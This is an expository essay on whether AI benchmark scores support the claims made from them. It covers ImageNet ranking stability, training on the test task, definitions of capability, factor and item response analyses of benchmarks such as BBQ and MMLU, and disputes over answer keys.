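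R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Nobody can observe the expected error, but the empirical error is a good estimate of it under the three conditions in the table. Contamination violates the first condition, because the model has already seen the items. SimpleQA does not meet the second, because its annotators selected questions for difficulty. A SimpleQA score therefore generalises only to questions chosen in the same way.

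The third condition can be checked with arithmetic. GPQA has 448 questions, and a system based on GPT-4 answered 39% of them correctly. Because the questions are a sample of those that could have been chosen, that score has a 95% margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points either way. With 10,000 questions, the margin would be about one point.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

Salaudeen and colleagues start from the claim someone wants to make. Their main distinction is between a criterion, which people can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular linear algebra textbook, and a construct, such as mathematical reasoning.

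Suppose a model does well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. A claim about Olympiad problems only needs evidence that the test covered a fair range of them and that the result holds in other settings. A claim about problems in a linear algebra textbook also needs evidence that Olympiad scores predict textbook scores. A claim about mathematical reasoning needs evidence that the test measures reasoning and not, for example, memory of similar problems.

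The textbook case shows a limit to the argument for defining a capability before testing it. If Olympiad scores reliably predict textbook scores, someone who cares only about textbook scores can use the Olympiad scores without defining mathematical reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues take this point from the education researchers Lissitz and Samuelsen, who objected to treating every question about a test as a question about constructs.

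People might base three claims on GPQA. The narrowest is that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. GPQA supports this fairly directly, since experts wrote the questions, and experts scored 65% on them, compared with 34% for non-experts who could search the web. Some subfields may still have too many questions or too few.

A broader claim is that the model can answer graduate-level questions across specialised scientific fields. GPQA has no questions on medicine or engineering and none that require a written answer, and the paper that introduced it didn't compare its scores with results on real graduate exams. The broadest claim, that the model has general reasoning ability, would require evidence that GPQA scores correlate with scores on other reasoning tests and reflect more than scientific knowledge, and the original paper contains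 neither.

Other frameworks, including Wallach and colleagues' four levels and evidence-centred benchmark design, mostly help people build new tests. Salaudeen and colleagues also want to help people who have to use existing ones, because nobody can build a new benchmark for every claim. This is practical, but someone who starts from a benchmark can always find a claim it supports by making the claim narrow enough, and that claim may be true but of no interest to anyone.

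Claims about constructs are also harder to check than the framework might suggest. Checking them requires what Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network, a map of how constructs relate to one another and to what people can observe. Psychologists have such maps for human intelligence, which link performance on mental arithmetic tests, for instance, to working memory. Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers have no equivalent.

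### The case for rankings

Hardt (2025) accepts most of the complaints about benchmarks and lists several in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*: researchers tune their models to the test, models exploit quirks in the data, and results often fail to transfer to the real world. Yet benchmarks guided a decade of progress in machine learning. Hardt explains this in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, arguing that rankings replicate from one dataset to another to a surprising degree, while accuracies do not.

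Most of the evidence comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In its best-known version, a model sorts photos into 1,000 categories, such as breeds of dog. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat its rivals on ImageNet by about 11 points, and for years afterwards researchers treated ImageNet scores as a measure of progress in computer vision.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photos from the same website, Flickr, and from about the same period, and gave crowdworkers the original labelling instructions. They then tested existing models on 10,000 new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the order of the models barely changed. A straight line summarises the results well:

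new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

Chance can't explain a drop of this size, because the margin of error for 10,000 images is about one point. Later models lost slightly less accuracy on the new images than earlier ones, which is why the slope of the line is above 1. This is evidence against adaptivity, the gradual tuning of models to a test that researchers reuse, because later models had gone through more of this tuning and should have lost more. Recht and colleagues couldn't rule out a form of adaptivity that causes the same drop in every model.

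They concluded that the new images were probably a little harder. To see how much the choice of images could matter, they built three test sets from the same pool of photos, based on the share of crowdworkers who had picked each photo as an example of its category. They removed wrongly labelled images by hand. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set with the least obvious photos, 3.2 points lower on the middle set and 2.1 points higher on the photos that workers had picked most often. That range of about 14 points is as wide as the spread in accuracy across nearly all the networks developed after AlexNet. An ImageNet score of 80% is therefore a poor guide to how often a model will be right on other photos.

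Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how accuracy can fall while the order stays the same. Each image has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill *s*. If difficulty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take two classifiers with skills of 1.5 and 1.0, and let σ² be 1. When μ is 0, they get 86% and 76% right. When μ rises to 0.5, they get 76% and 64%. Both do worse, but the better one stays ahead.

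Recht and colleagues don't present this as the true explanation, but it shows that the ranking view depends on something close to a single skill separating the models. If one model were better at recognizing dogs and another at recognizing vehicles, changing the mix of photos could reverse their order even if the photos were no harder overall.

The order also held less well among models with similar scores. The model that ranked first on the original test, with 82.9%, came third on the new one, and the model that ranked fourth, with 82.5%, came first. Both scored 72.2% on the new images. A buyer who wants the best model will often be choosing between models with scores this close.

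### A deliberately different ImageNet

The new test set closely resembled the old one. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested whether models would keep the same ranking on a dataset as unlike ImageNet as possible. They kept ImageNet's size, with 1,000 categories of 1,000 images each, but chose categories that weren't in ImageNet. They took the images from a huge web crawl and assigned them to categories by caption similarity, and nobody checked the labels. The two datasets look so different that a neural network could identify which one an image came from 97% of the time.

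They then trained nine well-known architectures on ImageNot from scratch. An architecture is the design of a neural network, before any training. Accuracies ran from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine architectures ranked in the same order on both datasets. The relative improvements also matched, with the best architecture about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on each.

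Salaudeen and Hardt knew what order to expect, so they could have kept adjusting the training until they got it. To prevent this, they gave every architecture the same tuning budget and changed the standard settings only when a network failed to train. They also chose famous architectures, each of which had marked an advance, and small variations on one design would be a harder test. When they trained the same architectures on CIFAR-10, a smaller set of images, the margins of error overlapped for most of the best ones.

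If the aim is only to rank models, a second annotator for every item, as SimpleQA had, may be a poor use of money. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports a proof that, when annotators are unreliable, it is best to collect only one label per item. The money saved can pay for more items.

Label errors can leave a benchmark's rankings unchanged. As a simplified example, suppose a fifth of the answers in the key are wrong at random, and no model gives the same wrong answer as the key. A model with a true accuracy of 90% will score 72%, and a model with a true accuracy of 80% will score 64%. Both scores are too low, but the models are still ranked correctly. The ranking may be wrong if the errors favour one model, as they might if a similar model wrote the answer key.

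### What ImageNet scores can support

The four steps show which conclusions from ImageNet results are justified. Freiesleben and Zezulka start with the ambitious conclusion that error rates on ImageNet reflect error rates on image classification in general. This combines three of the inferences in the table: from the test images to similar images, from ImageNet to other benchmarks, and from benchmarks to the task.

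They consider the first of these well supported, though some worry about adaptivity remains. The second does not hold for error rates. Accuracy dropped even when Recht and colleagues copied ImageNet's original procedure, and it dropped again on LAIONet, which tried to recreate ImageNet from web images and their captions. Shirali and Hardt, in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, trace the difference to people selecting ImageNet's photos by looking at them, which favoured stereotypical examples of each category.

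Rankings do much better at this step, though not perfectly. Kornblith and colleagues compared 16 models on ImageNet and on other image datasets. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe the order as almost perfectly preserved, while Salaudeen and Hardt note that it didn't replicate cleanly on some older and smaller datasets, despite a strong correlation. The order seems less stable for models that connect images with text. *LOVM* (2023) used ImageNet scores to predict how such models would rank on a range of datasets, and reports that the predictions missed the changes in order between datasets.

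Whether benchmark results support conclusions about image classification depends on what image classification is. ImageNet's makers included 90 breeds of dog to make the test harder, which is an odd emphasis for a general test of vision. Each photo has only one label counted as correct, although Shankar and colleagues estimated that about 20% of the photos could reasonably have several. The official scoring rule was meant to compensate by accepting any answer with the label among its top five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that a model could then get full marks for a photo of a miniature schnauzer by guessing "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan".

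Labels also became a problem for rankings as models improved. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) collected new labels that allowed more than one answer per photo. Among the weaker half of the models tested, gains on the old labels closely tracked gains on the new ones. The link weakened among the stronger models, several of which already agreed with the new labels more often than ImageNet's own labels did. Noisy labels may therefore be good enough to separate AlexNet from its successors but not to separate two excellent models.

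The fourth step narrows the original conclusion to a claim about order: an architecture that does clearly better on ImageNet will usually do better on other collections of natural photos. Freiesleben and Zezulka consider this enough to justify using ImageNet to track engineering progress. It does not support the broader claim that ImageNet measures "visual understanding," because understanding a scene, as Salaudeen and colleagues note, includes locating objects and working out how they relate to each other, and ImageNet does not test either ability.

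The ranking view therefore looks more like a result of applying Kane's method to ImageNet than a rival to that method. A ranking is also a conclusion, and it depends on assumptions about the models, the items and the scoring rule. For example, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swapped places on SimpleQA when wrong answers carried a moderate penalty.

Sometimes a benchmark's scores are more trustworthy than its ranking. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, 160 teams tried to predict how the lives of American teenagers had turned out, using surveys of about 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best model scored 0.19 for school grades and 0.23 for material hardship. When the organisers resampled the test data, a different model came first for school grades more than half the time. The scores showed clearly that all the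 teams had predicted poorly, even though nobody could say with confidence which team had the best method.

That result doesn't prove that life outcomes are unpredictable, because interviews with 40 of the families revealed influences that the surveys had missed, such as one student's strong support network outside her immediate family. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude more narrowly that predictions from the data usually available are very likely to be poor, especially for young people from marginalised groups.

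### Unequal preparation among language models

In the ImageNet studies, Salaudeen and Hardt trained every architecture on the same images, and nearly all the models that Recht and colleagues tested had learned from ImageNet's own training set. Most comparisons of language models lack this shared training data. Language models learn from different and often undisclosed collections of text, so one model may have had much more practice than another at the kind of question in the test.

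A developer who expects people to judge a model by multiple-choice exams might add thousands of other exam questions to its training data. This differs from contamination because the model needn't have seen any of the test items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call it "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They don't regard it as cheating, but they show that it distorts comparisons between models.

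Their main example is MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions at roughly college level. Newer models seemed to score higher than older ones for the same amount of training computation, which suggested that developers had found better ways to train them. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on the task before testing it. A chart from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems shows that old and new models then followed the same curve, so the newer models' apparent lead had come from better preparation for that kind of test.

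This is a serious problem for the ranking view because its supporters can no longer rely on their usual defence, that the order is right even if the scores are off. Hardt acknowledges this and compares the models to two students, a weaker one who has crammed for the exam and a stronger one who hasn't. Giving both models equal extra training is meant to show which is stronger.

The right ranking depends on what someone wants to know. A researcher testing whether a new training method is better should use the adjusted ranking. A company that needs a model to answer exam questions tomorrow should use the unadjusted one, because the company will benefit from the model's preparation whatever its source. The adjustment also requires training each model further, which developers of closed models may not allow.

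When a leaderboard orders models by their average rank across tasks, adding new models can also reverse the order of two existing ones. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks out of three. A's ranks are 1, 1 and 2, for an average of 1.33, and B's are 2, 2 and 1, for an average of 1.67, so A leads. Then two weaker models join, which come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, for an average of 2, while B's average stays at 1.67. B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed.

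Hardt reports that adding weak models can reorder the leaders on popular multi-task benchmarks, and that rankings are more sensitive to such irrelevant changes when the tasks are more varied. Averaging the raw scores would avoid the reversal in this example, but it would give more weight to tasks on which scores vary widely.

The stability of ImageNet rankings therefore doesn't carry over to language models in general, and Hardt makes the same point about multi-task benchmarks. Rankings are more likely to be stable when a research team compares designs it has trained on the same data, because the models are then equally prepared, as they were for ImageNot. But the designers of a public leaderboard of models from rival companies would need to show that the order stays the same under new items, equal preparation and reasonable changes to the scoring rule.

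### Guiding progress and certifying readiness

Even a perfectly reliable ranking can't show that the top model is good enough for a particular job. In the Fragile Families Challenge, the winning entry for school grades still predicted them poorly. Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, uses this difference between ranking models and judging whether one is good enough to explain why arguments about benchmarks so often stay unresolved. Researchers defend benchmarks as a compass that shows which changes improve models, while critics attack them as certificates that a system is ready for use. Both can be right because they are talking about different uses of the same score.

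Koyejo, who also worked on *Measurement to Meaning*, borrows a distinction from the evaluation of educational programmes. Formative evaluation helps improve something during development, and summative evaluation judges whether the finished product works. A development team mostly needs to know whether this week's version is better than last week's, while someone deciding whether to release the system needs a score that is meaningful without a comparison to another version.

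A benchmark's mistakes also harm different people depending on how it is used. A team that trusts a misleading benchmark during development may waste a round of training, which mostly harms the team itself. If someone releases an unready system because of a flawed test, the harm falls on its users, who usually had no say in the test. This is a good reason to demand stronger evidence before release, though a misleading development benchmark can still waste a lot of work if a whole field follows it.

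Interviews with practitioners suggest that many already treat benchmarks this way. In *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people who had used benchmarks in their work or had decided against it. According to Koyejo's summary, all of them used benchmarks to compare models. Those in academia considered public benchmarks suitable for tracking research progress. Those in product development and policy often found them inadequate for important decisions, because the benchmarks had poorly defined targets or didn't reflect how people would use the system. Even benchmarks that an organisation had built for its own purposes were sometimes inadequate.

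The nineteen interviews show that practitioners can find a benchmark useful for comparison and still refuse to base a decision on it, though they can't show how common these attitudes are. To make benchmarks more useful for decisions, Hardy and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers collect private data and take steps to prevent contamination.

A company that distrusts a benchmark can try the system on a small scale before committing to it. Regulators have less freedom to experiment, and the companies they regulate have an incentive to optimise for whatever test the rules specify. Regulators still rely on benchmarks. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, for example, refers to them as one indicator for classifying models by systemic risk. Koyejo notes that certification works in narrower fields such as aviation and medical devices, but that nobody has yet developed an equivalent for general-purpose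 AI systems.

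## Which capabilities does a task involve?

Certifying a system for a job requires knowing which capabilities the job involves. Subramonian and colleagues list this question first and describe two ways to approach it. A designer can start from an application and work out what its users need. Alternatively, the designer can start from a capability that interests linguists, or that seems essential to a general language system, and devise a task that a model can't do properly without it.

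Designers with different aims can produce very different tests of what sounds like the same task, such as answering questions about photographs. A designer who wants to help blind people would collect questions that blind people ask, such as which tin they are holding, and a model would need to read labels in blurred or badly framed pictures. A designer interested in spatial reasoning might take sharp pictures and write questions about which object is behind which.

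Basing a benchmark on an application keeps it relevant, but most applications need several capabilities, so a low score doesn't show which one is missing. Results are easier to interpret when a task is built around one capability, if the task can't be done without it. Even then, a wrong answer is weaker evidence than a right one, because a model that has the capability may still misread the question.

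### Different capabilities under one name

For each of the eight tasks in their survey, Subramonian and colleagues took the two to four benchmarks that participants mentioned most often. They read the papers that introduced these benchmarks and labelled the capabilities that the authors said they were testing. The capabilities listed for the same task overlapped but often differed.

For summarisation, XSum and CNN/Daily Mail are both collections of news articles with reference summaries, but they were meant to test different capabilities. XSum was meant to test whether models can produce novel language, handle linguistic phenomena and cope with various domains, while CNN/Daily Mail was meant to test whether models have knowledge from outside the benchmark. A program that copies the most important sentences out of an article would do badly by XSum's standards, because its task was deliberately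 chosen not to favour copying. The same program might satisfy a reader who mainly wants an accurate summary.

Language understanding is the only capability that both papers list. It is also the vaguest, so its appearance in both doesn't show that the authors have the same task in mind. Differences between the lists don't necessarily show disagreement either, because authors may leave out a capability to save space or to please reviewers.

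### What it means to have a capability

A model's success or failure when asked to do something doesn't by itself show whether it has the capability. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin illustrate this in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) with the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If Kevin gets one vase right, he may have guessed. If he gets many wrong in a dark room, he may still have the ability but need better light. If he gets every vase right, he may have memorised which ones are fakes, or be picking out the vases in poor condition, which happen to be the forgeries.

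Harding and Sharadin say a model can do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X when it "tries" to do X. Background conditions include the prompt and the procedure for choosing each next word. A model counts as trying when the best explanation of its output is that the output is an attempt at X, but Harding and Sharadin don't claim that models have intentions.

One practical way to test whether an output is an attempt at a task, such as addition, is to vary the input. Changes that matter for the task should change the output, and other changes should not. Suppose a model answers 57 when someone asks for 23 + 34. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the + sign. If the user has told the model to answer 57 whatever the question, the answer is still correct, but it won't change when 23 becomes 24,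 so it isn't evidence that the model can add.

To evaluate a model, a researcher would write many queries, run them under several sets of background conditions and discard every output that fails a test chosen in advance. The model has the capability if it reliably succeeds on the remaining queries under at least one set of conditions.

A fair comparison may require a different prompt for each model, because a shared prompt can understate what a particular model is able to do. HELM, a large study of language models from 2022, used the same prompts for every model, which is reasonable if the goal is to learn what an ordinary user would get.

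Harding and Sharadin discuss several problems with their own account. If a model attempts only a narrow range of queries, its success on them is little evidence that it has the capability. For translation, it is hard to find an irrelevant change to the input, because almost any rewording should alter the output. Behavioural tests can't distinguish between two capabilities that always produce the same behaviour, so some questions may require looking inside the model.

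The hardest case is a model trained so thoroughly that it never attempts hate speech, whatever the prompt. Perhaps it would still succeed if it tried, yet it seems odd to say that it can produce hate speech. As a possible fix, Harding and Sharadin suggest requiring that some action likely to achieve the result be practically available to the model.

Two papers give simpler definitions. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a problem as within a model's capability if the model's probability of solving it exceeds a set threshold. This is easy to calculate and rules out lucky guesses, but a model that had memorised the answer would also pass, because its probability of solving the problem would be close to 1. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar items. On that view,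 a single failed item doesn't show that the model lacks the capability, because the cause might be ambiguous wording or a fault in how the software read the answer. Both definitions are useful for reporting results, but a designer worried about memorisation or shortcuts still needs something like the test with changed inputs.

### Demands the designer did not intend

Almost every item requires more than the capability in the benchmark's name. A model also has to follow the instructions, put its answer in the right format and have any background knowledge the question requires. These extra demands are a problem for discriminant validity, since a model can lose marks for something the designer did not intend to measure.

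Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found several examples when they tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. For bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles, they told the models to reply with a single word. But 52 of the 1,000 items required a two-step route, such as "west north", so a model that followed the instruction could not answer them correctly. Forty-seven models got all 52 wrong. On the Dyck benchmark, Llama-2-70B gave no answers that the software could score.

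Refusals also lower scores. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions that the team sampled from it. The team counted refusals as wrong answers, so the model could not have scored above 33.4% even if it knew every answer. On Harding and Sharadin's account, those 666 refusals were not attempts and are no evidence of what the model knows.

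Desai and colleagues looked for format problems by comparing their results with HELM's. The two studies shared 14 benchmarks and three models, but only HELM's prompts included worked examples that showed what an answer should look like. On four benchmarks with free-text answers, the three models' ranking differed from HELM's. The average correlation with HELM's scores was 0.25 on those four and 0.74 on the other ten.

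Three models are very few for this check. HELM tested the base versions of the Llama 2 models, while Desai and colleagues tested the chat versions, which may explain part of the difference. The outputs are stronger evidence, because they showed that models were losing marks for the form of their answers.

A designer can run similar checks before release. They can test for format by grading a sample of "wrong" replies by hand, or by adding very easy questions in the same format, since a model that gets 1 + 1 wrong is probably struggling with the format. They can test for background knowledge by stating the necessary facts in the question and seeing whether scores rise. For example, if a word problem about cricket becomes much easier once it explains the rules, the original problem was partly testing knowledge of cricket.

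A designer can also label every item with the abilities it requires, then use the pattern of successes and failures to infer which abilities a model has. If a model does well on arithmetic in short questions and badly on anything with a long passage, the passages are the likely cause. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) describes a statistical method for this kind of inference. The method can show that models with similar overall scores have very different abilities, and it doesn't require comparison with many other models. However, it does require the designer to label the items' demands correctly.

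### Two statistical models

Other methods start from the scores of many models and look for abilities that would explain them. A latent factor model assumes that a few unobserved quantities, called factors, lie behind the scores on many benchmarks. With one factor, it is

xᵢⱼ = μⱼ + λⱼfᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here xᵢⱼ is the score of model *i* on benchmark *j*, μⱼ is the benchmark's average score, fᵢ is the model's level on the factor, and εᵢⱼ is error. The loading, λⱼ, shows how strongly the benchmark depends on the factor.

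The correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings on the factor, if the factor and the scores are standardized and the errors are unrelated. Suppose a reasoning test has a loading of 0.9, a knowledge test 0.8 and a politeness test 0.3. The reasoning and knowledge tests should then correlate at 0.72, while the politeness test should correlate at only 0.27 with the reasoning test and 0.24 with the knowledge test.

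Suppose instead that reasoning and knowledge are two factors that correlate at 0.95. The expected correlation between the two tests becomes 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.68. With 53 models, the standard error of a correlation this size is roughly 0.07, which is too large to distinguish 0.68 from the 0.72 expected if they were a single factor. Failing to separate two capabilities in a small set of models is therefore weak evidence that they are the same.

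Item response models work with single questions. The one-parameter version gives the probability of a right answer as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on an item of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 1 and a 27% chance at difficulty 2. For a model with an ability of 0, the chances are 50%, 27% and 12%. The formula implies that every model finds the same items hardest. If some models are good at history and bad at algebra while others are the reverse, one ability per model can't reproduce the results, and a version with two abilities will predict them better.

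### What 56 benchmarks measured

Desai and colleagues used this idea to check whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each one was supposed to measure. Seventeen tested capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation), and 39 tested safety (seven concepts, including bias, privacy and refusal). The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters.

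They dropped four benchmarks as saturated, meaning that the gap between the best and the median model was less than 5% of the score range. They dropped another four, including bAbI and Dyck, because of the format problems. That left 48 benchmarks for comparing rankings and 37, with right-or-wrong marks, for comparing single items.

If capability labels are meaningful, two reasoning tests should rank models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do. Tests of the same capability did rank models similarly, but mostly no more similarly than tests of different capabilities.

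The item-level results were similar. For each pair of benchmarks, the team fitted one item response model with a shared ability and another with a separate ability for each benchmark, then used both to predict whether held-back answers were right. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Separate abilities improved AUC by an average of 0.016 for two reasoning tests, 0.002 for two knowledge tests and 0.011 for one of each. On average, then, separating the abilities helped no more for a reasoning test and a knowledge test than for two reasoning tests. For comparison, the gain was 0.062 when they paired tests of refusing harmful requests with tests of wrongly refusing harmless ones.

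Only summarisation separated from the other capabilities. Its two benchmarks, XSum and CNN/Daily Mail, were also the only ones the team scored with ROUGE-2, which counts the word pairs a summary shares with a reference. The separation could therefore come from the scoring rule rather than from summarising itself.

Rankings on safety tests with the same label often correlated weakly or negatively, especially for bias, refusal and safety detection. A word such as "bias" may cover several things that have little to do with each other, so Desai and colleagues don't take these low correlations as proof that the tests are bad.

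### When the format matters more than the concept

Campbell and Fiske, who introduced the idea of comparing convergent and discriminant validity in 1959, warned that two tests may agree because they share a method. Desai and colleagues found signs of this with BBQ, a benchmark that uses questions about people to test for social bias. Rankings on BBQ's gender and race items were more alike than rankings on gender items from different benchmarks. If the benchmarks measured gender bias and racial bias as separate, consistent properties, the reverse should have been true.

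They also tried to predict how strongly two benchmarks correlate from whether they share a concept or a scoring format. The formats were multiple choice, free text with an exact answer, and free text with a language model as judge. Sharing a format had a coefficient of 0.275, and sharing a concept had one of 0.138. When the team grouped the formats only by whether a language model was the judge, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058.

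Those figures probably overstate how well anyone can separate the effects of format and concept. Nine of the ten refusal tests in the analysis used a language-model judge, and none of the reasoning or comprehension tests did, so format and concept largely coincided. The most informative case is the one multiple-choice refusal test, whose model rankings were closer to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of other refusal tests. But choosing an option from a list may be a different activity from refusing a request.

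### A bias test that tracks reasoning

One question in BBQ is who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

To find out which of these matters more, Desai and colleagues took BBQ's average correlation with reasoning tests, ignoring plus and minus signs, and subtracted its average correlation with other bias tests. The result was 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23), so BBQ accuracy correlates more strongly with reasoning than with other measures of bias. This matters because developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model.

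One DecodingTrust test asks whether a person with a given age, sex, race and education earns more than $50,000, and penalises differences between groups. Scores on this test correlate more strongly, though negatively, with scores on knowledge tests than with scores on bias tests. A model that knows more about real inequality may produce larger differences between groups and get a worse score, which would explain the negative correlation.

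The BBQ result doesn't prove that the benchmark measures only reasoning. Bias tests correlate so weakly with one another that even a modest correlation with another kind of test can be stronger. Models that reason better may also rely less on stereotypes, in which case BBQ could measure both reasoning and bias. A developer who reports only BBQ accuracy can't tell these possibilities apart, and it would be sensible to report BBQ's separate bias score too.

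Desai and colleagues have published their scores, so the designer of a new benchmark can run this kind of check with fairly little work. The designer would test some of the same models on the new items and see which existing benchmarks the results resemble.

### One ability, bigger models or poor tests?

Several things could explain why reasoning and knowledge tests rank models so similarly. Models may have a general ability that helps with both. Larger models with more training may be better at everything, much as older children have both bigger feet and larger vocabularies. Or both tests may partly measure skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

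Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that ordinary factor models often produce a dominant "capability" that mostly reflects a language model's number of parameters. Psychologists don't have this problem, because a person's size doesn't predict their test results so well. Computer scientists have instead used scaling laws, which predict performance from model size. But their method ignores measurement error, and the capabilities it extracts are hard to interpret and overfit the original benchmarks.

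Kearns combines the two approaches in a "structured capabilities model", in which an AI model's size influences its capabilities, and its capabilities influence its scores with some error. Using results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, Kearns found that the structured model fitted the data better, relative to its complexity, than an ordinary factor model and no longer produced the dominant factor. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than the scaling-law approach.

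A simpler calculation shows how much size can matter. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.9 across models, and each also correlates at 0.9 with the logarithm of model size. The correlation that remains after allowing for size is

(0.9 − 0.9 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.47

Two tests that looked almost interchangeable now look only moderately related, so a designer could learn quite a lot by running both on models of the same size.

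This doesn't rule out a general ability, since larger models may score higher because they have more of it. Desai and colleagues did not remove any general dimension from their comparisons of different concepts, but they suggest doing so in future work. They got similar results when they analyzed models released before and after October 2024 separately, so the pattern is not limited to one generation.

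### The audit of MMLU

A much larger study suggests that some capabilities are distinct, but only slightly. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analysed the answers of 1,000 open models to every question in MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. They used a two-parameter item response model, which adds a number for how sharply each question distinguishes strong models from weak ones. They then compared the 19 science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) subjects with the other 38.

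Ability in STEM and ability in the other subjects correlated at 0.965. The estimate was reliably below 1, and a statistical model with two abilities predicted held-out answers better than one with a single ability. So the two abilities are not identical, but there would have been little chance of detecting the difference with 53 models. About 83.5% of the models had nearly the same standing on both. Those that stood higher in STEM tended to be tuned for reasoning, such as Qwen2-72B, and a single score is most misleading for them.

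Paquin and Jain go further and conclude, on weaker evidence, that MMLU mainly tests recall of facts. They treat STEM as a rough stand-in for reasoning, though they acknowledge that college biology requires a lot of recall and that formal logic is in the non-STEM group. They also measured features of each question's text, such as sentence structure and the density of names, to see what makes questions hard. Together these features explained only 3.57% of the variation in difficulty. Under the strictest test, only the density of names had a reliably different effect in the two groups. A higher density made STEM questions harder but had no effect on non-STEM questions.

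They also report that 22% of the top 50 models on the full exam fall out of the top 50 on STEM. This may be a practical reason to report separate scores, but we can learn little about reasoning from it. When they replaced STEM with random groups of whole subjects of a similar size, 22.4% fell out, so STEM changes the top 50 about as much as a typical group of subjects would. When they used random sets of single questions, as many as STEM has, 14.4% fell out, which suggests that much of the effect comes from using a shorter test.

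The evidence best fits the view that abilities are distinct but improve together as models grow and train on more data, and that scores also correlate partly because tests share formats. All three studies used existing models, so they can't show how much of the shared improvement reflects a general ability. Researchers could learn more by training a model on many new facts without extra reasoning practice, then testing both its knowledge and its reasoning. If knowledge improved and reasoning didn't, the two would be separate capabilities, however closely they correlate on a leaderboard.

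### What correlations cannot settle

Even with perfect statistics, a designer must still decide what a term like "reasoning" means. As with MATH and FrontierMath, scores alone can't show whether two reasoning tests give conflicting results because one is faulty or because they define reasoning differently. Desai and colleagues therefore ask designers to document the scope and limits of the concepts they test.

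They classify MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams, as a test of knowledge, although its authors say the exams assess both professional knowledge and the ability to make clinical decisions. They classify DataImputation, in which a model fills in missing entries in a table, as a test of reasoning. Someone who classified the benchmarks differently could find a clearer separation between reasoning and knowledge, or none, from the same scores.

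Some concepts are useful even if their parts don't correlate. Doctors assess newborn babies with the Apgar score, which adds up scores for five signs, including heart rate and breathing. Desai and colleagues note that the signs need not rise and fall together for the total to be useful. A designer could similarly build a benchmark for "readiness to work as a medical assistant" from knowledge, tact and accurate record-keeping, even if the correlations between them were low.

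Two concepts can be different even when their scores are highly correlated. Suppose scores for correct final answers and valid reasoning steps correlate at 0.95 across a hundred models. A company choosing between those models could save money by checking only the answers. But a teacher would still have good reason to care about the steps, because a student who copies an invalid proof with the right answer has learned something false.

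## How can the correctness of a solution be contested?

Suppose a model answers 12 metres to a physics question about how far a ball travels, but the answer key gives 15. The key may be wrong because the question's author made an arithmetic mistake. Or the question may not specify whether to ignore air resistance, so 15 is right on one reading and 12 on another. Now suppose the model answers 15, but only because it made two mistakes that cancelled out. Most physicists would not accept the solution, even though the answer is right.

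Subramonian and colleagues ask designers how people might contest which outputs are correct and which methods are acceptable. If the answer key is wrong, designers need to correct it. If a question has two right answers, they need to clarify the wording or add the second answer to the key. People can only tell that an answer was reached badly by looking at the working.

A model can lose a mark for a defensible answer either because the answer key is wrong or because the question has two right answers. Asking more people who know the subject can help distinguish these cases. If the key says 15 and they all arrive at 12, the key is probably wrong, but if they stay split between 12 and 15, the question probably has two right answers.

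### From formal proofs to summaries

A formal proof leaves very little room for dispute, because everybody who runs a proof checker on it gets the same result. People can still argue about whether the formal statement captures the problem that mathematicians cared about. Some problems are also hard to state formally. *About FrontierMath* gives this as one reason why Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, did not use the proof-checking language Lean for its collection of unsolved problems. A problem may also ask for a mathematical object that doesn't exist, and Epoch will update the benchmark if mathematicians accept a proof of that.

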